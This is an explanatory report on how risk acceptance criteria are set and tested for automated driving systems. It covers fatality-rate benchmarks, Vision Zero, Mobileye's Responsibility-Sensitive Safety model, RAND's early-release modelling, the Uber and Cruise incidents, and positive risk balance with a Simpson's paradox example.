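# Zero-Failure Claims and Statistical Acceptance Criteria for Autonomous Systems

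## What it means to accept a risk

An acceptance criterion sets how much risk, and of what kind, may remain in a machine when people put it to use. Such criteria are hard to write for autonomous systems because no human operator watches each move to catch mistakes, and designers cannot list all the surroundings in which the system will work. Makers and politicians sometimes promise that there will be no deaths or failures. Safety engineers usually choose a number or a comparison that the system must meet, and a statistical test of whether it does.

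Most of the evidence on the subject comes from cars. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver supervising. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. The ODD might cover only city streets for a taxi service, or only motorways for a self-driving lorry. A driverless car has nobody aboard to decide that the weather is too bad to travel, as an airline pilot can. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore argue that staying inside the ODD has to count as part of the car's safety.

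Most of the evidence comes from cars, because governments have long collected data on human driving and crashes are common enough to count. US law also requires ADS operators to report their crashes, including those with only minor damage. The fleets are now large, too. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have nothing comparable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as one of the field's difficulties the lack of a shared baseline across organisations.

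The rest of this report uses one example, in which a company wants to run driverless cars across the United States and a regulator compares them with human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died in US traffic crashes over about 2.99 trillion vehicle-miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Traffic Safety Facts 2013 Data* (2015) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), written for the research organisation RAND, used this rate as its benchmark and is the best-known study of how many test miles a driverless car needs. The rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 but was back near its 2013 level in 2025, at an estimated 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

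### From hazard to residual risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) gives the example of a car hitting a pedestrian. Any car driving in public traffic could do this, but the hazard stays latent until the car does something dangerous near a pedestrian, such as failing to slow down. If nobody can then prevent the collision, the pedestrian gets hurt. The injury is the harm, and severity is how bad it is. Exposure is how much the system operates in situations where the harm could happen. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

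Engineers can reduce the risk at any part of this chain. Better sensors make failures to brake less frequent, a route that avoids schools in the afternoon reduces exposure, and a lower speed makes injuries less severe.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) turns the chain into a number by multiplying crash probability, consequences and exposure for each driving scenario, then adding up the results across the ODD. As an invented example, suppose the fleet meets a pedestrian crossing in the dark 50,000 times in every 100 million miles, hits one in 100,000 of them, and kills one in five of those it hits. The scenario then contributes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The sum over all scenarios is the fleet's expected death rate, which the regulator can compare with 1.09.

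What it means to accept a risk depends on what counts as harm. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, uses the broader term "loss", which also covers property, the environment and animals. Koopman and Widen recount that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured a person, so a benchmark of deaths per mile omits them all, even though delaying a fire engine is clearly a safety problem.

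Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. It never reaches zero for a car in open traffic, because developers cannot foresee every situation, which leaves gaps in their requirements and therefore in their tests. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that careful development can reduce this inherent risk but never eliminate it. Caution also has limits, since a car that stops at every doubt is of little use as transport. Engineers therefore use "safe" to mean free from *unacceptable* risk. Nolte and colleagues contrast this with dictionaries and some legal writing, where the word tends to mean free from any risk. A company and its passengers can therefore agree that the cars must be safe but mean different things by it.

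### Why a rate needs its unit

A rate of harm is the number of harmful events divided by an amount of activity. The deaths of 2013 give very different rates depending on how activity is measured.

| US traffic deaths in 2013, divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| 100 million vehicle-miles | 1.09 |
| 100,000 residents, per year | 10.35 |
| 100,000 registered vehicles, per year | 12.26 |
| 100,000 licensed drivers, per year | 15.42 |
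| 1 million vehicle-hours, if the average speed were 25 mph | 0.27 |

These differences matter when comparing a driverless fleet with ordinary traffic. Kalra and Paddock imagined test cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Each would cover 219,000 miles a year, compared with about 11,200 for the average registered vehicle in 2013. If such a fleet were exactly as dangerous per mile as human drivers, it would cause about 239 deaths a year per 100,000 vehicles, compared with 12.26 for ordinary traffic. The per-vehicle rate would be almost twenty times higher because each car drives almost twenty times as far. Both rates are correct, but a passenger can judge only from the per-mile rate whether a given trip has become safer.

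Residents of a city may care more about deaths per person per year. If driverless taxis halved the death rate per mile but were so cheap that people travelled three times as far, road deaths would rise by 50%.

Comparisons between kinds of transport have the same problem. Evans, Frick and Schwing (1989), in *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, objected to the familiar comparison of 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air with 24 by road. The airline figure counts passenger deaths per passenger-mile, while the road figure counts all deaths, including pedestrians, per vehicle-mile. The effect can be large. For 2023, NHTSA gives 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, and USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* gives 0.53 per 100 million passenger-miles for people in cars and trucks.

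The numerator of a fatality rate needs as much care as the denominator. The 32,719 deaths of 2013 happened in 30,057 fatal crashes, which involved 44,811 vehicles. Per 100 million miles, that makes 1.09 deaths, 1.01 fatal crashes and 1.50 vehicles in fatal crashes. A fleet operator will naturally count the fatal crashes that its own cars were in, and that count should be compared with the human rate of 1.50. An operator with a rate of 1.3 would be doing better than human drivers on this measure, but would look worse if its rate were compared with 1.09 or 1.01.

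Some miles are also more dangerous than others. According to NHTSA, the death rate per mile in 2013 was 6.6 times higher on rural local roads than on urban interstates. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles therefore suits only a fleet that can drive anywhere a person can. Kalra and Paddock note that a vehicle restricted to certain conditions would need a different benchmark.

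### Criterion, true rate and evidence

People who argue about whether the fleet is safe enough may be arguing about how safe it should be, how safe it is, or how anyone knows.

The acceptance criterion sets how safe the fleet should be. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer sets one under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. The developer picks a benchmark, here 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and derives from it the highest rate of harm that it will allow. It may also apply a safety factor. With a factor of two, the fleet would have to stay below about 0.55. Driving cannot show whether two is the right factor, because the choice depends on how much safety people want.

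The fleet's true death rate depends on the cars, their software and the places where they drive. Nobody can observe this rate directly. It has to be estimated from deaths and miles driven, and when deaths are rare, the count depends heavily on chance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of completing its first 100 million miles without a death. Such a record is therefore some evidence about the fleet's true rate, but much weaker evidence than it may appear.

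The validation target is the test result that the developer and the regulator agree to take as evidence that the fleet meets the criterion. For the 1.09 benchmark, Kalra and Paddock calculated a target of 275 million miles without a death, at a confidence level of 95%. At that confidence level, a fleet whose true rate was exactly 1.09 would complete the 275 million miles without a death only about one time in twenty, and a worse fleet would do so less often. This does not mean that a fleet that passes has a 95% chance of being safer than human drivers.

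A fleet's true death rate, the maximum acceptable rate and the confidence level can change independently. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes use a 50% confidence level for vehicle components. That would cut the fleet's target from 275 million miles to about 64 million without changing the cars' safety or the maximum acceptable rate. A good fleet can also fail the test. If its true rate were 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the human rate, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, so failing would be weak evidence of danger. The test protects the public against approving a bad fleet, but it also rejects many good ones.

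The test miles must also resemble the system's intended use. Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 requires a developer to argue that its testing covers the situations the system will meet in service, including hazardous ones that nobody has yet identified. For example, 275 million miles without a failure on quiet desert highways would be little evidence that a fleet is safe in Manhattan.

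### The families of criteria

Evidence can narrow the range of plausible true rates, but somebody still has to decide what rate to allow. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the US nuclear regulator, therefore treats acceptable risk as a decision. Surveys of what people think they would tolerate can help whoever makes that decision, but they don't settle it.

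Britain's Health and Safety Executive distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it, in a text that ONR, the country's nuclear regulator, publishes. Tolerating a risk means a "willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. Accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is". By these definitions, a regulator that licenses the fleet for two years and demands monthly crash reports has tolerated the risk. Most writing on driverless cars uses "acceptable" for both attitudes.

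The criteria in use fall into five families. Suppose the fleet's true rate is 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles and everyone knows it.

- None at all: the fleet must cause no deaths, so it fails.
- Less than now, or positive risk balance (PRB): the fleet must cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces, so on deaths it passes, at 0.8 against 1.09.
- Nothing unreasonable, or absence of unreasonable risk: no remaining risk may be one that society would judge unacceptable, so the fleet fails despite its good total if, for instance, it keeps hitting children who step off school buses.
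- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the company must go on reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, so the fleet fails if a cheap repair would bring 0.8 down to 0.6.
- Below a fixed number: the fleet must stay under a limit set in advance, so it passes if the limit is one death per 100 million miles, whatever human drivers happen to achieve.

Whether the same cars with the same record pass or fail depends on the family of criteria used. The standards leave much of that choice to the developer. ISO 21448 lists several of these principles and permits others. Under UL 4600, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Koopman and Widen point out that the developer also defines what "safe" means in that argument. A company that knows roughly how its fleet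 performs can therefore choose a criterion that the fleet will meet.

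## Zero-failure promises and demands

"No deaths at all" is the simplest of the five criteria to state, but people mean at least four different things by it.

- A goal: society works towards zero deaths, usually with no date attached.
- A forecast: a carmaker or politician predicts that the technology will end crashes.
- A condition of acceptance: one serious failure is enough to take the system off the road.
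- A conditional guarantee: engineers prove that the system will cause no crashes as long as certain assumptions hold.

Someone whose goal is zero deaths can welcome the driverless fleet with 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, because that rate is closer to zero than the human rate of 1.09. But if they make zero deaths a condition of acceptance, they have to ban the fleet after its first death.

### Sweden's Vision Zero

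In the mid-1990s a Swedish minister asked the managers of the national road administration what the country's long-term target for road deaths should be. Claes Tingvall, the new director of traffic safety, answered zero. In 1997 parliament unanimously adopted the idea under the name Vision Zero. Norway, the Netherlands, New York and many other places have since followed.

Vision Zero is a policy that aims for nobody to die or be seriously injured in road traffic. According to *This is Vision Zero*, a statement by Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration, this aim only brings roads into line with workplaces, railways, ships and aircraft, where people already take it for granted that accidents should kill nobody. Vision Zero tolerates crashes. Its supporters prefer roundabouts to traffic lights, for example, because roundabouts tend to have more crashes but at lower speeds, so fewer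 people die. They expect road users to make mistakes and hold the designers of roads and vehicles responsible for making those mistakes survivable.

Lie, Tingvall and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicles*, apply the same reasoning to driverless cars. These cars will also make errors, so they will need seat belts, airbags and safe speeds like any other car. A rule against all crashes, including minor ones, would force them to drive much more slowly. They would have to drive slower still if they could brake only at the 0.2 g that passengers find comfortable. From 50 km/h, a car needs about 49 metres to stop at 0.2 g, against 12 metres at 0.8 g. Although they are leading supporters of Vision Zero, Lie and colleagues propose a target above zero for fully automated cars. They suggest the standard of trains and airliners, which they put at a twentieth of today's risk in a car. A twentieth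 of the US benchmark is about 0.05 deaths per 100 million miles, or some 1,600 deaths a year if every American car met it.

The moral case for the goal is that any target above zero seems to permit some deaths. Police forces don't aim for an economically optimal number of killings, and supporters of Vision Zero think road agencies shouldn't aim for an optimal number of deaths either. They accept only temporary compromises with cost and speed. The goal also keeps up the pressure to improve, because a company that only has to beat human drivers can stop at 1.08.

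Critics reply that nobody will ever reach zero, and that people give up on impossible goals. Some psychological evidence supports the second claim, since harder goals increase effort only until the gap between goal and performance becomes discouraging. Supporters answer that movements for equality or freedom have pursued goals they could approach but never fully reach. Sweden also set an interim target of 220 road deaths for 2020, and came close to it in 2019. Lie and colleagues report that Sweden's road deaths fell from about 17 per 100,000 people in the mid-1960s to about 2. The fall began three decades before Vision Zero, so the policy can explain only part of it.

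A second complaint is that the goal doesn't set priorities. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that a country spending without limit on road safety has less left to prevent other causes of death, and may end up with more deaths overall. Elvik's calculation relied on a link between national income and mortality, which defenders of Vision Zero consider too uncertain to support the conclusion. They are probably right about the calculation, but money spent on a road still cannot be spent on a hospital. TØI's *Ethics and transport safety policy*, a 2005 Norwegian report, asked whether Vision Zero is really more ethical than the alternatives. One sceptical answer is that trying to eliminate deaths may differ little in practice from trying to reduce them as far as possible.

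The most relevant criticism for driverless cars is that zero-failure targets encourage people to hide failures. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and others have argued that in firms with zero-accident targets, workers hide injuries for fear of blame and managers hide them to protect their bonuses. This is a serious worry when a company's licence depends on a clean record and the company holds most of the data. It is less of a worry for national road policy, because police and hospitals count deaths independently of the road agency.

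### From human error to "zero crashes"

General Motors has advertised a future with "zero crashes, zero emissions, zero congestion". The usual argument for such forecasts is that human error causes more than 90% of crashes, so replacing human drivers will prevent them. Elaine Chao, then US transport secretary, cited 94% when introducing federal rules meant to encourage driverless cars, according to Popular Science. Vice reports that NHTSA, on its website, called the figure the "critical and tragic fact" behind the life-saving potential of automated vehicles.

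The number comes from a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events leading to it, and in 94% of cases they attributed it to the driver. But NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which published the result, warns against interpreting the critical reason as the cause of the crash. If a driver crashes after misjudging a bend that is badly lit and too sharp for the speed limit, the survey would normally record one critical reason. That could well be the driver's misjudgement, although better lighting might also have prevented the crash. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, pressed NHTSA to drop the claim. NHTSA had done so by the time of her interview in Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

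Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, removing them would not prevent that many, because computers also make driving mistakes. According to AutoVision News, Philip Koopman made this point to US legislators and said the biggest myth in the debate is that computers will automatically reduce road deaths.

In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reexamined the same survey to see which errors automation would remove. The researchers imagined that every vehicle was self-driving, had sensors that never failed, and made the same decisions about risk as people do. Such cars would avoid the 23% of crashes due only to failures of perception and the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver, such as one who was drunk or asleep. The other two-thirds could still happen. Planning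 errors, including speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40% of the crashes, and a car that drove as fast as its passengers wanted would repeat many of them.

If deaths fell in proportion to crashes, the US death rate would drop from 1.09 to about 0.07 per 100 million miles under the popular inference, but only to about 0.73 under the IIHS scenario. The two forecasts use the same survey but differ tenfold because they make different assumptions about how the cars will drive. Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds* recounts an objection from an industry consortium, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, that IIHS had wrongly limited what automated cars could prevent. The objection has some force, since a developer can program a car never to speed, and IIHS itself had called for designers to put safety ahead of passengers'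 preferences. The one-third figure is therefore best read as a warning about cars that drive like people. The crash records of driverless fleets are better evidence than either forecast.

### Mobileye's conditional guarantee

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought in 2017, proposed a narrower promise, that a self-driving car will never *cause* a crash. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim to prove this using a model they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argue that no one can promise a car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars on all sides, can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. It could avoid such situations only by staying parked.

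RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, must take care where it cannot see well, and must avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. The rule about hitting from behind shows how the proof works. On a single-lane road, the rear car must keep at least this distance from the car in front:

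d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to react, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B or less. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

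Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second, or 67 mph. The rear car reacts in half a second, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The formula gives a safe distance of 79 metres.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous whenever the gap is smaller than the safe distance. After its reaction time, the rear car must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof starts from the fact that no crash can happen while the gap is safe. The safe distance allows for the worst that the front car may do, so if the gap becomes unsafe, a rear car that brakes this way will recover a safe gap or stop without a crash. The same reasoning applies to each later dangerous episode. The car can also work out a limit for each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest one, which keeps the computation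 manageable. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that no collisions occur along the direction of travel.

The guarantee holds only while the assumptions do. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 90 metres and may crash if it follows at 79. A developer could allow for a front car that stops instantly, but the safe distance would then be 135 metres and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. A regulator would then be deciding which rare events the car may ignore, which is a decision about acceptable risk. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the related point that RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

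The proof also covers only the car's decisions and assumes that the brakes work and that the car has detected what is around it. For sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues return to probability and set a target of one death per billion hours of driving. At 30 mph, that is about 0.003 deaths per 100 million miles, less than 1/300 of the human benchmark. They expect about 100,000 hours of recorded data to be enough to validate the sensors, because the car would have separate sensing systems that back each other up. That works only if the systems rarely fail together, and heavy rain, for instance, might impair several at once.

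"Never at fault" is also a weaker promise than "never in a crash". If a drunk driver runs into a stationary robotaxi and kills its passenger, the robotaxi has complied with RSS, but the death still counts toward the fleet's total. There would be no crashes if *all* road users kept to the rules and assumptions of RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call utopia, but real drivers do not keep to them. A fleet could be blameless in every crash and still have more deaths per mile than human drivers if it braked so unexpectedly that people kept running into it.

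### When one failure is too many

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) predicted that some people will always insist on eliminating risk altogether, because they accept mistakes from humans but not from machines. Surveys give more detail on how common this demand is. A fleet can pass a zero-failure test by completing a set number of miles without a failure, but zero failures as a condition of acceptance has no mileage limit, so a fleet that keeps driving will eventually violate it.

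A fleet that meets the standard of Lie and colleagues, a twentieth of the human death rate, has about a 42% chance of at least one death in its first billion miles. Over ten billion miles, which Americans drive in little more than a day, a death is almost certain. A regulator who withdraws the fleet after its first death is therefore reacting more to how far it has driven than to how safe it is.

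One event can still reveal something that averages hide, such as a defect that will recur. It can also be a harm that a human driver would have avoided. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) argues that robotaxis are especially vulnerable to such "freak" accidents because people compare the outcome with what would have happened without the machine. Nobody sees the crashes that a robotaxi prevents. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for driverless accidents may delay systems that would substantially reduce risk.

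### What waiting might cost

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, tried to quantify that delay. It compared three policies that would let Americans buy automated cars once the cars were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Using the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, those thresholds are roughly 0.98, 0.27 and 0.11.

In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) describe a model that estimates annual road deaths with and without automated cars. The user supplies assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars get safer, how fast automated cars spread, whether they encourage more travel, how fast they improve, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded. Kalra and Groves stress that the model predicts none of these. They ran it for 500 possible futures. Over 15 years, the 10%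 policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all of them, sometimes by hundreds of thousands. Over 30 years, it saved more lives under every combination they tried, in many cases by more than half a million, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of these futures in detail, over a longer period.

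| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, automated cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Almost all the benefit comes after the cars have improved and are widely used. If they drove a fifth of all miles and were 10% safer, road deaths would fall by 2%, or about 650 a year at the 2013 level. If they drove four-fifths of all miles and were 90% safer, deaths would fall by 72%, or about 23,600 a year. The case for early release therefore depends on whether selling slightly safer cars now would bring much safer ones into wide use sooner.

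Kalra and Groves thought wide deployment would make the cars improve faster, because the software learns from experience on the road. They accepted that waiting would lead to few extra deaths if the cars could improve quickly without wide deployment, but thought this implausible. Later events give some reason to doubt them. Nobody could buy a fully driverless car in 2020, and Waymo developed its service with a comparatively small fleet. All its driverless miles up to mid-2026 equal less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in one year. If cars with so little experience turn out to be much safer than human drivers, developers did not need mass sales of barely safer cars in order to learn. Adoption would still take decades after that, so a long delay in allowing much safer cars would still lead to many avoidable deaths.

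The adoption assumptions favor the late policy, since buyers in that example take up the nearly perfect cars ten years faster. The model's inputs do not include a public backlash. RAND quotes Kalra's warning that one crash by a relatively safe car could bring the industry to a halt, with perhaps the greatest loss of life of all. By a rough calculation, early release would still save more lives on average if the chance of a backlash was below 47%. This assumes that only early release could set off a backlash, and that the backlash would cancel all the savings in lives up to 2070. The threshold comes from just two of the 500 futures, but it suggests that backlash is a reason for caution more than for waiting until the cars are perfect. The study itself concluded that a "middle ground" might save the most lives. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of the driverless vehicle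 company Nuro, and said that this had no influence on the work.

Even if the arithmetic is right, early release raises a moral objection because it exposes people on the road today to risks so that others will be safer in 2050. The 10% policy may not avoid this problem, even though its cars are supposed to be safer than the average driver when they go on sale. Nobody can be certain of a 10% advantage at that stage, and some people could face more risk even if the average risk falls. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of total deaths falling while more cyclists die, which society might well reject.

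Testing experimental cars on public roads also raises a problem of consent, because pedestrians, unlike passengers, have no chance to agree to the risk. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) compares road testing with medical research on emergency patients who cannot consent, where community approval can partly replace individual consent. It argues that companies may then owe the public their cars' safety data in return. Sharing that data answers the objection better than forecasting lives saved, because the people exposed to the risk can then check whether it is justified.

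### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS, the system had trouble identifying her, failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, and did not take the right evasive action. The NTSB found that the car's human safety operator was looking at a mobile phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its poor oversight of operators. Uber halted its road tests for months, and at the end of 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

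There were grounds for stopping the tests after a single death. Uber's cars had driven only a few million miles, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 3% chance of a death in three million miles. The investigation also found faults that were likely to matter again, such as software that made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Those findings were a better reason to stop the tests than the death alone.

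On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and stopped. Because its software had misclassified the collision, the car then began pulling over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The dragging was a failure of the automated system that most human drivers would have avoided. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to correct the software.

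The failure to disclose did more lasting damage. Cruise told journalists and officials about the first impact but did not make the dragging clear. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate reported that employees had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

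None of this proves that a demand for zero failures led Cruise to keep quiet. But a regulator can weigh a crash against millions of other miles only if it trusts the company's account of both. Companies have a reason to withhold that information if any crash brings severe penalties, and a reason to disclose it if concealment does.

At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco in October 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if such cars made the roads safer overall. "I think that society will," she replied, according to Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says* (2025). She said of serious incidents that "we don't say whether, we say when", and that Waymo plans for them, according to *Waymo's co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*. Daily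 Dot reported that many people found the remark callous. Yet it was more candid than a slogan about zero crashes, and Mawakana also called for companies to be open about their safety records. She added that Waymo does not think in terms of how many incidents are allowable, so her answer gave regulators no figure to hold the company to.

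## Positive risk balance and the human-driver benchmark

Positive risk balance (PRB) requires a system to be safer than human driving, so a regulator can use human driving data to set a figure that a company must meet. Someone must first decide which human drivers to count, in which cars and on which roads. Those decisions can affect the result as much as the quality of the system does.

### From the German rules to the ISO standards

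In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to write ethical guidelines for the technology. The commission was chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, and included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a Catholic bishop. Its *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017) contains twenty rules, and positive risk balance (PRB) comes from rules 2 and 3.

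Under rule 2, licensing an automated system is justifiable only if the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Rule 3 adds that risks technology cannot remove do not rule out automated driving, provided the balance of risks is fundamentally positive. Rule 2 also sets the complete prevention of harm as the objective, but the commission did not make it a condition of acceptance.

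The rule requires a promise because a new system has no crash record when its maker applies for a licence. Somebody therefore has to forecast the harm, and the commission did not specify how.

A 2019 white paper from the car industry proposed ways to demonstrate PRB, and in 2020 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on developing and validating an ADS. In April 2025 ISO replaced it with ISO/TS 5083 (*Road vehicles*, 2025), a technical specification that contains requirements as well as guidance. Its clause on defining risk acceptance criteria lists "quantitative risk balance" among its example solutions. PRB, which the commission had made a condition of licensing, is therefore only one option for a developer who follows the specification. This may change, because ISO marked the specification for revision in December 2025.

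### PRB as an inequality

PRB compares two sums:

Σ m(c) × w(s) × a(c,s) < Σ m(c) × w(s) × h(c,s)

Here c is a driving condition, such as a wet city street at night, and s is a severity of harm, such as death or serious injury. The system drives m(c) miles in condition c. Its rate of harm per mile is a(c,s), and the human rate is h(c,s). The weight w(s) reflects how bad harm of severity s is. The left side adds up the expected harm over all conditions and severities with the system driving, and the right side does the same for people driving the same miles.

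The weights given to deaths and injuries can decide whether the balance is positive. Suppose that over 100 million miles human drivers would cause 1.0 deaths and 8 serious injuries, while the system would cause 0.8 deaths and 12 serious injuries. The system would cause 0.2 fewer deaths but four more serious injuries. Its balance is positive only if a serious injury counts for less than one-twentieth of a death, and crash data cannot determine that weight. A developer can avoid choosing weights by requiring an improvement at every severity, but this criterion is stricter than PRB and would reject some systems that most people would want.

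Writers also disagree about whether matching human drivers is enough. The German commission asked for a reduction in harm. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines PRB as being no less safe than a human driver, and ideally safer. The difference can matter in law, but it hardly matters in statistics, because no test can distinguish a system that equals human drivers from one that is very slightly better.

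PRB is related to an older railway principle called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". It requires a new rail system to be at least as safe overall as existing systems of the same kind. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* gives a slightly stricter version, in which the new system must be safer than its predecessors. "Globally" refers to total risk, so a designer may accept a little more risk from the doors in return for a larger reduction in risk from the brakes.

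GAMAB gets stricter as technology improves, because each safer system becomes part of the benchmark for the next. Suppose three generations of driverless cars each cut the death rate by 10%, from the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to 0.98, then 0.88, then 0.79. Under GAMAB, a fourth generation would have to match 0.79. Under PRB, it would only have to beat human drivers, so a company could fit cheaper sensors and let the rate rise to 1.08.

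### A misleading average

Both sides of the inequality use the same miles, m(c). A company that compares its fleet's overall rate with the national average breaks this condition and can reach the wrong conclusion about whether its fleet is safer than human drivers. In the following invented example, people drive half their miles on freeways and half in cities, while the system drives 90% of its miles on freeways.

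| Deaths per 100 million miles | Freeways | Cities | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, 50% on freeways | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| The system, 90% on freeways | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| Human drivers, if 90% on freeways | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The system is 20% worse than human drivers both on freeways and in cities. Its overall rate of 0.72 is 28% lower than the human average of 1.0 only because it spends most of its time on the safer roads. If people drove the same mixture of roads, their rate would be 0.6, and the system's rate would be 20% higher than theirs. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

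The same mistake can make a system that is safer than human drivers look less safe. If a robotaxi fleet has 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles on freeways and 1.2 in cities, it is 20% safer than human drivers in both settings. But if it drives 90% of its miles in cities, its overall rate is 1.12, which is 12% above the human average.

Real differences between roads, such as the more than sixfold gap between rural local roads and urban interstates, are easily large enough for this. Koopman and Widen list many other factors that a fair comparison would have to match, including light, weather, road maintenance, local driving customs, vehicle type, and the number of pedestrians and cyclists.

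Nobody can match all of these conditions, because each additional one divides the human crash data into smaller groups, and soon a group has too few deaths to estimate a rate. A very large safety advantage would make this problem less serious. If a system had a tenth of the human death rate, an error of 20% or 30% in the benchmark would not change the conclusion. Koopman and Widen make this point, but add that requiring such a margin would demand much more safety than PRB does.

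### Which human driver?

Legislators have chosen different human benchmarks, and sometimes more than one in the same law.

| Law | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping | A competently and carefully driven manual vehicle |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on driverless vehicles | A manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations |
| Germany's AFGBV, on permits for driverless vehicles | In one passage the usual risk of local traffic, in another an improvement on human-driven vehicles |
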